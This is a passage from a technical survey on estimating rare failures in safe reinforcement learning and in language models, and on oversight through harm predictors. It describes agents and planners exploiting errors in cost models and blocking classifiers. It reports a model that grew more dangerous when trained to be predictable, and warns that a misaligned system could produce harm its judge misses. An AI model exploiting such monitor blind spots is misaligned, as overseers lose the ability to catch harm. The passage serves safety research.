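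This works only if the assumption is true. If the floor beside the ledge is slippery and the last slip has a probability of 0.5, the true risk is 0.0005, five times the model's estimate of about 0.0001. One visit to state 4 isn't enough to detect this error.

The agent also has to know that a slip in state 4 means a fall. A designer may supply a rule, for example that the robot has fallen if its body is less than 30 centimeters above the ground. The model then has to learn only the dynamics, or how states follow one another. Without such a rule, the agent has to train a cost model to predict whether a state is unsafe. The cost model learns from observed violations, so having few of them is a problem again.

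### Errors that grow with each step

If a model overestimates each of the robot's four slip probabilities by 10%, it overestimates the risk by 46%, because 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46. If it underestimates each by 10%, its estimate of the risk is 34% too low. Over 20 steps, a 10% overestimate at each step would make the estimate 6.7 times the true value. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a network tends to make the same error in similar states.

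Predicted positions also drift, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. After a few steps, these inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes later predictions worse. Researchers call this compounding error.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, derive a limit on the total effect. For a rollout of H steps without discounting, the real and imagined costs differ by at most

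H · ε_c + ½H(H − 1) · c_max · ε_P

ε_c is the average error in the predicted cost of a step, and c_max is the range of possible costs in one step. ε_P is the average error in predicting the next state, measured as the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event. The second term grows with the square of H because a wrong prediction at one step affects the costs of all later steps. For 14 steps and a cost of 0 or 1, this term is 91ε_P. Even with perfect cost predictions, ε_P would have to be about one in a million to guarantee that the risk estimated from imagined rollouts is within 0.0001 of the real risk.

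With the settings in the paper, the bound exceeds the largest possible error once ε_P is above 0.16. Nobody can currently measure ε_P that precisely. The training data gave only upper limits of about 0.7 for each agent, and this estimation method would give a positive number even for a perfect model. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore conclude that they cannot calculate a useful safety margin from the bound.

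### Penalties for predicted failures

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) introduces Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which avoids long rollouts by assuming that a violation always follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. An irrecoverable state is not yet a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. For example, a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian may already be too close to stop in time. The designer must specify which states are violations but doesn't have to identify the irrecoverable ones.

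For training, SMBPO treats a violation as permanent. The agent stays in the unsafe state forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an agent on its way to an unavoidable failure can collect at most r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. A safe agent gets at least r_min at every step. Adding up the discounted rewards shows that every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

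C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty must exceed 0.106 per step, or 10.6 in total. If failure could take 500 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 151 per step. In this setting, a designer can use the formula to calculate a penalty that will make the agent safe, although Ray and colleagues objected that designers can't know such a penalty in advance.

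The formula assumes perfect predictions, so a second theorem allows for errors. It assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. If some action still looks at least as good as receiving r_min forever, the agent's choice is safe. The practical algorithm replaces this worst case with an average over an ensemble of models, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because planning for the worst case made exploration too cautious.

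It also applies only to deterministic environments. The four-state robot falls from state 4 only one time in ten, so none of its states makes a fall unavoidable. An appendix sketches an extension to random environments. There, an action is irrecoverable if even the best later behavior leaves a failure probability of at least p, and failure is assumed to follow within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula for C divides by qγᴴ − p. But q can't exceed p, as the appendix also states, so the divisor is negative, and no penalty meets the condition when rewards can be positive. A different formula wouldn't help. Two actions with risks just below and just above p are almost equally dangerous, so under any fixed penalty, a small difference in reward can make the riskier one look better.

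The SMBPO experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner, a four-legged walker and a humanoid. The runner had to keep its head off the ground, and the others had to stay upright. SMBPO ran 10-step rollouts from states in the replay buffer, and 90% of each training batch came from these rollouts. It earned similar or higher rewards than four model-free methods, including Recovery RL, with a fraction of their total violations. The same model-based method without the penalty learned about as fast but had more violations, so a model alone doesn't make an agent safe. Larger fixed penalties substantially reduced violations but slowed learning.

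These agents began with random actions, and an untrained walking robot falls often, so their models probably learned from many real falls. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can predict a kind of failure missing from its data.

The horizon also has to be long enough for the agent to predict an unavoidable failure. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If its model makes 20 predictions per second, that is 50 steps, five times as many as SMBPO used. Longer rollouts would cover the full stop but let prediction errors build up more.

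### When the agent must learn the cost too

For many tasks, nobody can write a rule that identifies violations. For a self-driving car with only camera images, the rule would have to separate dangerous images from safe ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, therefore learn both the dynamics and the cost. They point out that a cost model can be highly accurate overall even if it classifies every state as safe, because nearly all of its examples are safe.

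They use two remedies for this imbalance. First, the cost model consists of boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, which they consider more robust to imbalanced data than a single neural network. Second, they store safe and unsafe examples separately, as some critics do, and limit the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. When violations are very rare, this limit leaves little training data. With three violations and a limit of ten safe examples for each, the cost model would train on at most 33 examples.

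The robust cross-entropy method then plans as follows:

1. It draws many random sequences of future actions.
2. An ensemble of dynamics models predicts where each sequence leads.
3. The method averages the predicted rewards over the ensemble, but at each step it uses the highest cost that any of the predictions gives.
4. It keeps the most rewarding sequences among those with an acceptable cost. If there are none, it keeps those with the lowest cost.
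5. It draws new sequences similar to the ones it kept and repeats the process.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

On Safety Gym tasks, this led to far fewer violations than earlier methods. But the ensemble's predictions differ only in where the robot will go. The same cost model scores all of them, so if its training data didn't include a certain hazard, the highest predicted cost is still 0.

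*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji et al., 2023) uses a world model that compresses camera images into a short description of the situation and predicts future descriptions, rewards and costs. One version plans 15 steps ahead at every decision, and another trains a policy on 15-step rollouts. On five camera-based navigation tasks, the second version earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower costs. On a racing task where each step with a skidding wheel had a cost of 1, its average cost was 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for the same kind of world model without safety training, which earned less than 2% more reward.

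The evidence about the cost model's accuracy is indirect. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 per episode for the camera-based tasks because the learned models can predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state. With a limit of 0, the planner might reject every plan. Over a 1,000-step episode, a limit of 2 allows an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step. A robot that falls once in 10,000 such episodes has an average cost of 0.0000001 per step, so its risk would be too small to distinguish from the prediction errors that the limit allows for.

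Giving unsafe examples more weight in the cost model's training sometimes reduced the agent's costs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between safe and unsafe data. When they stopped training the world model to reconstruct its images, costs no longer fell. For two tasks with simple sensor readings instead of images, they calculated the cost from the predicted readings rather than with the learned cost model. Having a known rule for the cost helped enough that they could set the cost limit to 0.

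Even with a perfect world model, a planner can miss costs that fall beyond its horizon. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that planned 15 steps ahead using the real simulator as its model. It struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it had no cost critic to estimate costs beyond those steps. Adding a critic extends the horizon but reintroduces errors in the critic's estimates.

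### How many hazards a cost model finds

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, report the accuracy of their cost model directly. Their method, ITES, breaks a long task into subgoals about ten steps apart. It uses the cost model to choose safe subgoals and a world model to check the path to each one. They keep the rollouts short because the world model diverges beyond ten steps.

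In one task, a four-legged robot walks through a maze and incurs a cost of 1 for every step too close to a wall. The cost model trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. After 30,000 random steps, it identified only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reliable. Balancing the training data can't add unsafe states that the robot hasn't reached yet. The hazards in this maze are wide strips along every wall, and a rare hazard would take much longer to find.

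The trained robot reached its goal in 88% of episodes at an average cost of 15.2, under the limit of 25. SafeDreamer had a lower cost of 13 but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that most of the low-cost methods in this task stood still, so a low cost is weak evidence that an agent has learned to recognize hazards. In another maze, ITES reached the goal in 35% of episodes at an average cost of 183, under the limit of 200.

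Rare rewards can cause the same imbalance. On a navigation task that rewarded only reaching the goal, SafeDreamer scored 0.5 and ITES scored 8.64. Gorbov and colleagues attribute SafeDreamer's result to a reward model trained on too few successes.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, point out that an accurate model needs data from unsafe states, which a safe agent avoids. Their agent carries out a planned action only if its critics rate the action as at least as rewarding as the policy's usual choice and no more costly. Otherwise it follows the policy. This protects the agent from bad plans that the critics can recognize. But if the critics estimate a cost of 0 for both actions, the choice depends only on the estimated reward.

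### How much imagined costs fall short

Shmueli and Shperberg measured how much a world model's costs can differ from the real costs. They trained teams of agents on battles from the video game *StarCraft* and on tasks where several agents control one robot. In the battles, the cost is the number of units the team loses, plus the surviving units if the team fails to win. In the robot tasks, the robot has to stay below a speed limit.

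The world model made learning much faster. After 100,000 interactions, its agents had lower costs than two model-free methods in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and cost limit. The stronger of those methods needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions to catch up in a typical case. But the world model's agents never met a limit of zero losses, and the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of the 18 runs where Shmueli and Shperberg could compare predicted and real costs. The average underestimate was 33% in battles between two groups of eight soldiers and 35% for a running robot.

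An exact formula splits this gap into errors in the current step's cost and errors in predicting the next state that make the future look too safe. In the battles, the average error in current costs was less than 1% of the real cost, but the predicted next states consistently looked too safe. For the running robot, the two measured errors accounted for only about a tenth of the gap.

The cost model can have a small average error and still fail to predict which steps are dangerous. The team's real cost in these battles averaged 0.083 per step, so a model that predicted 0.083 at every step would have an average error of zero, but its predictions would be the same for dangerous and safe steps. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that they haven't measured how often their model predicts the steps when a unit is lost.

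A test with different weights on cost showed that the predictions were still good enough to improve the policy. In these battles, a cost of 8 is as bad as losing every unit.

| Weight on cost | Average cost per battle | Battles won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (agents ignore costs) | 5.28 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Adjusted using real costs (reached 0.54) | 2.05 | 95% |
| Adjusted using imagined costs (reached 0.22) | 2.49 | 95% |

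A weight of 5 made the agents avoid fighting until time ran out, which counted as a total loss. Adjusting the weight with imagined costs kept it too low because the model underestimated the cost. Adjusting it with real costs avoids that bias, and this worked here because the agents lost units in almost every battle.

### A penalty that grows without limit

Shmueli and Shperberg also give an example of a failure that no weight can fix. An agent with a cost budget of 0 chooses once between two actions. The model has learned the rewards correctly, but its data don't include the violation.

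| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent chooses the action with the highest reward minus the weight β times the predicted cost. The safe action is worth 0. The unsafe action is worth 1 − β · 0 = 1 for any β, because its predicted cost is 0. The agent therefore takes the unsafe action and incurs a real cost of 1. This exceeds the budget, so β rises, but the agent's choice does not change. With a step size of 0.01, β reaches 10 after 1,000 violations and keeps growing.

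The agent would have switched to the safe action after about 100 violations if the model had predicted the true cost of 1, but after about 10,000 if it had predicted 0.01. Rescaling the predictions, as Shmueli and Shperberg do in training, can correct predicted costs that are too low by the same factor, but it can't distinguish between two actions that both have a predicted cost of 0.

The example assumes that the violation never enters the model's training data. In practice, an agent that violates its constraint at every step would soon produce examples for the model to learn from. But if the unsafe action rarely causes a violation, the model, like a critic, first trains on a long run of safe outcomes that support the wrong prediction. The theoretical bound is not misleading here, because ε_c is 1, but calculating ε_c requires the violation that is missing from the data.

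### Plans that exploit the model's errors

An agent that plans with a model tends to choose plans that the model wrongly rates as safe, just as a policy favors actions whose risk its critic underestimates. Suppose every shortcut past the ledge ends in a fall, but the model wrongly predicts a safe arrival for 1% of them. If the planner simulates 500 shortcuts and the errors are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one looks safe. If shortcuts also bring more reward than the long way around, the planner will choose one that the model got wrong, so the agent will fall almost every time. Simulating more plans would help if the model were perfect, but here it makes a fall more likely.

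This search may explain some of the underestimated costs in the *StarCraft* battles, but it can't explain all of them. The predicted next states looked too safe by a similar amount when the agents ignored costs, and those agents' objective did not directly reward finding errors in the predicted costs.

Short rollouts limit such errors, and using the worst prediction from an ensemble rules out plans that depend on a mistake in only one model. Neither method helps when all the models share the mistake, as they may if none of them was trained on data from the ledge. The agent would then discover the mistake only by carrying out the plan.

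## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same query can get a harmless reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. Safety training makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that outputs too improbable to appear in testing can still occur in public use, because people use the models so much.

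If one reply in a million is harmful, a model that answers a million queries a day gives one harmful reply a day on average. By the rule of three, a developer would need three million replies, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

### Chance in the reply and chance in the query

Researchers estimate two different probabilities. For a fixed query c, the chance lies in the reply:

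R(c) = P(the reply is harmful | the query is c)

The other probability concerns a distribution D of inputs. The model always picks its most probable token, which makes its reply to each input predictable, so the chance lies only in the input:

P(the model's reply to x is harmful), where x is drawn from D

In public use, both the queries and the replies vary, and the overall rate of harm is the average of R(c) over the queries users send. Two models can have the same rate of one in a million even if one has this risk on every query and the other is safe on nearly all queries but gives a harmful reply half the time to one query in 500,000. Repeating a single query a million times would probably reveal the first model's risk, but it would reveal the second's only if the tester happened to choose one of its dangerous queries.

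### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated R(c) for 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. The queries contained no jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training). A second language model, the judge, scored every reply from 0 to 1, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of queries with at least one harmful reply. In a greedy reply, the model always picks the most probable token.

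| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 random replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B could give harmful replies far less than 74% of the time, because a query with a risk of only 0.0001 per reply has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000. The judge's mistakes also add up over so many replies. But even if every reply flagged as harmful from Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, the judge would be wrong about only one reply in 50,000. If it errs equally often on the other models, false alarms can explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

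Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal is a copy of the model whose internal activations are altered to make harmful replies more common. Every token adds a factor to a reply's weight, so long replies cause the same trouble as long episodes. To limit this, the altered copy writes only the beginning of the reply and the original model writes the rest, which makes the later factors equal 1. They also mix some of the original model's probabilities into the copy's at each token. This protects less than mixing whole normal episodes into a proposal. With a 10% share for the original model, the weight of one token can't exceed 10, but the limit for 20 tokens is 10²⁰. If the copy almost never writes some kind of harmful reply that the original gives, the estimate will also usually be too low, as with the robot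 whose tester knew about only one room.

With 1,000 replies per query, most of the method's estimates agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that the method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate risks of about 0.0001 from 500 replies. At that risk, an ordinary sample of 500 replies would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time. They also tested the method on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

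The agreement is weaker evidence for the smallest risks, because the comparison leaves out queries none of whose 10,000 replies were harmful. If a query with a true risk of 0.00001 stays in, its brute-force estimate is at least 0.0001, which is ten times too high. Estimates far below 0.0001 therefore have no independent check.

The estimates also change greatly with the wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million (9.3 × 10⁻⁷) with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest paraphrase. If users chose the 25 paraphrases equally often, the average risk would be at least 0.0076, about 8,000 times the risk of the original wording, even if the other 24 were safe. Picking the highest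 of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the risk, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model handles the request safely.

### Rare inputs to a predictable model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of estimating how often inputs from a given distribution produce a rare output. Wu and Hilton care about outputs that never appear in training because a model may get many more inputs in deployment than in training, and because attackers can search for the rare inputs that cause harm.

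"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small language models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was harmless and easy to define: the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular target token. Reference probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. The chosen targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. A random sample of that size contains, on average, fewer than one input that produces the target.

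They compared two families of methods. The first is importance sampling over inputs. One version samples an input token more often if it tends to raise the target's score. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The random walk did better on larger models, and the other version did better on smaller ones.

The second family, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates the target's probability under that distribution. It therefore doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. The main example is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which splits the activations from each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

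For example, a target might appear only when two internal signals are both strong, each of which is strong for one input in 10,000. The sample would contain each strong signal six or seven times but almost certainly not both together. QLD would combine them and estimate a probability of one in 100 million, which is correct if the signals are independent. If one signal makes the other 100 times as likely, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is 100 times too low.

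Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation in these experiments, and both did better than naive sampling. But Wu and Hilton give a case where searching for inputs can't work. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a seemingly random 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a given number is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. An estimator that treats the output as random gets the right answer, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

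### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Comparing such estimators requires a rule for how bad each error is. Since squared error barely registers an estimate of zero, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate p̂:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and many of their methods often returned zero, so they fitted a correction to each method's estimates before scoring them. Fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

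Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that remains finite at zero:

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability over all points between it and the estimate. A higher α gives more weight to points near zero, which increases the penalty for underestimates. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. The true probability always has the lowest loss, so α only changes how heavily different errors are penalized relative to each other. The table lists the loss for several errors when ε = 0.

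| Estimate | α = 0 (squared relative error, halved) | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times too high | 40.5 | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 10 times too low | 0.405 | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 1,000 times too high | 499,000 | 59.3 | 5.91 |
| 1,000 times too low | 0.499 | 59.3 | 992 |
| Zero | 0.5 | infinite | infinite |

At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor give the same loss. The choice of α can change which estimator looks best. Suppose a cautious estimator is always ten times too high, while a second one is exactly right for 49 targets out of 50 and 1,000 times too low for the other. At α = 1.5, the second estimator has the lower average loss, 1.19 compared with 2.96. At α = 2, the cautious estimator has a much lower average loss, 1.40 compared with 19.8.

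Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal between QLD, which tends to overestimate, and a new estimator that applies multilevel splitting to a model's internal activations. The new estimator measures closeness to the event by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, and it keeps the closest 40% of 2,000 sets of activations in each round. It moves the activations at random, guided by a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations, instead of simulating the rest of an episode again. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes about 23 rounds.

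On Wu and Hilton's targets, the average losses were:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting is usually closer to the truth, but it severely underestimates some targets, and the loss at α = 2 penalizes such errors heavily. A developer who mainly fears missing a catastrophe should therefore prefer QLD here, while one who also wants to avoid false alarms may prefer splitting. Neither method is accurate by ordinary standards. At α = 1.5, a loss of 17.3 is what an estimator would get if all its estimates were wrong by a factor of about 110.

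Splitting's lead at α = 1.5 also depends partly on the rarest targets, whose reference probabilities are uncertain. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5.

Importance sampling did worst at both values of α, although it had done better than QLD in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Its estimates for the rarest targets were often zero, and the new loss scores those zeros without a correction. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the QLD code that had made QLD look worse. However, the penalty for a zero depends on ε. With the value they used at α = 1.5, the penalty is about 1,065 if the true probability is one in a million, but only 30 if it is one in a billion. An estimate about 290 times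 too high also gets a penalty of 30, so even this loss can give a small penalty to an estimator that misses the rarest events completely.

Splitting avoids most estimates of zero by relying on a fitted distribution, and the thickness of that distribution's tails can determine the result. In a test with 12 targets on random hexadecimal text, the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 11 targets when the fitted distribution was a bell curve, for one when it was the heavier-tailed default, and for none when its tails were even heavier. The method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. It takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

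### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

Developers also want to know how bad the worst query will be when a model answers far more queries than they can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this with extreme value theory. Since a 0-or-1 label has no tail to fit, they use each query's risk R(c), which is nonzero even if the model has never given a harmful reply to that query. They convert each risk into a score

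ψ = −ln(−ln R(c))

and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the share S of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. Under the assumption, −ln R for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, a test with 1,000 queries might produce the first two rows below, and the line would give the other three.

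| Number of queries | −ln R for the riskiest query | Risk of a harmful reply to that query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.000045 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

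Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence in place of R(c), because calculating it takes only one run of the model. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts using their importance sampling estimates of actual harm. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to a test set and accurately predicted how likely the highest risk among the remaining paraphrases was to exceed various thresholds. This was easier than forecasting for public use, because the remaining set was only about twice as large as the test set and both contained paraphrases of the same requests.

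In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out why such forecasts go wrong. Having only a few high scores adds noise, which makes forecasts based on ten scores slightly too high on average. Forecasts can also be too high or too low if the true tail bends away from the line. The most dangerous error happens when the test lacks a rare kind of query that will occur in public use. If 0.32% of queries are of that kind, a test with 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries and can't predict harm from the rare kind.

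Forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and they underestimated it for all eleven language models they tested.

Their remedy is to train the model to make its risks easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. A model can reduce this error by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one version without safeguards against this, the highest probability of revealing a secret password rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. They therefore allowed only adjustments that aimed to lower a query's risk. The squared forecast error then fell by a factor of about 60 in the password task and 14 for an agent that had to avoid traps, and the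 worst risks also fell. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. They tested only new examples of the kinds of queries used in training, so it remains unclear whether forecasts would improve for other kinds.

### What the estimates depend on

The accuracy of a harm estimate is limited by the judge that decides which replies are harmful. If one reply in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50,000, the estimate will be about 21 times the true rate, and more samples won't correct it. Missing half of all harmful replies would only halve the estimate. But misses can do more damage if they affect a whole category of harm, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harm that its judge can't detect. Wu and Hilton avoided judge errors by using a single target token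 as the event, but a developer could easily filter out that token. They suggest defining more realistic events through another model's answer to a question, which would make the estimate depend on a judge again.

Most of the methods also need access to the model's internals. Importance sampling over replies requires the probability of every token under both the original model and the altered copy. QLD and splitting on activations require the model's activations. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they need no altered copy. They periodically shift the sampling toward unfinished replies that seem likely to become harmful, but identifying these replies still requires the model's activations.

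The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's replies. It generates artificial prompts from random numbers and uses splitting to find those that cause extremely long or repetitive output. It worked with as few as 200 queries, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose internals are not public. The estimates changed substantially with how the prompts were generated, so Eshra and colleagues present the results as a standardized comparison between models, not as rates to expect in public use.

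Estimating the actual rate requires knowing what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) takes the beginnings of anonymized conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Using real conversations makes the inputs much more realistic, but the method still counts failures directly, so it can't measure very rare ones precisely.

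Past conversations may also be a poor guide to future ones, because people find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst risks at a large enough scale. For the model that is dangerous on one query in 500,000, a popular new jailbreak might raise that share to one in 500. The rate of harmful replies would then rise from one in a million to one in 1,000 without any change to the model.

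## Oversight that depends on a predicted probability of harm

A harm predictor is any learned model whose estimate of the chance of harm decides what an AI system may do. It scores an agent's action before the agent takes it, or a language model's reply before the user sees it. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the action or reply, replaces it with a safer one, or sends it to a person. Otherwise it goes ahead. Examples include a cost critic that blocks a robot's next step and a classifier that filters a chatbot's replies.

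Developers usually describe such a predictor by its detection rate (the share of harmful actions it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it flags). When harm is rare, both rates can look excellent even if the system works badly.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the predictor flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. A million actions then divide as follows:

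| | Flagged | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.01%, the same as the base rate of harm.

The consequences depend on what happens after an alarm. If the system blocks the action, it gives up 101 harmless actions for each harmful one it stops. This is worthwhile when the harm is a catastrophe and the harmless actions are easy to replace. If a person takes a minute to review each alarm, a million actions require 168 hours of review, and the reviewer sees a real case about once every 100 minutes. A reviewer who has grown used to false alarms and approves 10% of the harmful actions flagged adds about 10 missed harms to the 1 that the predictor misses.

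### Choosing the best approved action

These calculations treat the actions as a random sample, but an agent chooses its actions for their reward. Suppose that one of an agent's 1,000 candidate actions is harmful and also brings the most reward, and that the predictor misses it 5% of the time. An agent that takes the approved action with the most reward will take the harmful one whenever the predictor misses it, which is 5% of the time. An agent that chose at random among the approved actions would take it only 0.005% of the time, because it would also have to pick it out of about 1,000. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, but the first agent causes harm a thousand times as often. A test on randomly chosen actions would measure the lower rate.

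The risk rises with the number of harmful actions that bring more reward than every harmless one, as it did for the planner that simulated many shortcuts past the ledge. With 10 such actions and independent errors, the predictor misses at least one 40% of the time. The agent almost never takes a harmful action that brings only an average reward, even without a predictor.

Whether the errors are random also matters. If camera noise causes the misses, the agent takes the harmful action in 5% of its attempts. But most predictors give the same input the same score every time. With such a predictor, an agent that faces 20 situations where it could cause harm might behave safely in 19 of them and cause harm at every attempt in the other. Since the harmful action is rewarded there, further training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

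### A classifier that takes over from a person

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this kind of oversight on agents learning to play three Atari games. The method has three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocks the action and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
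2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The Blocker takes over, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

They first set the Blocker's threshold very low, so that it blocked too much, and then raised it until the agent could learn the game. An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
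| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame drop from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The agents still learned to play well. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

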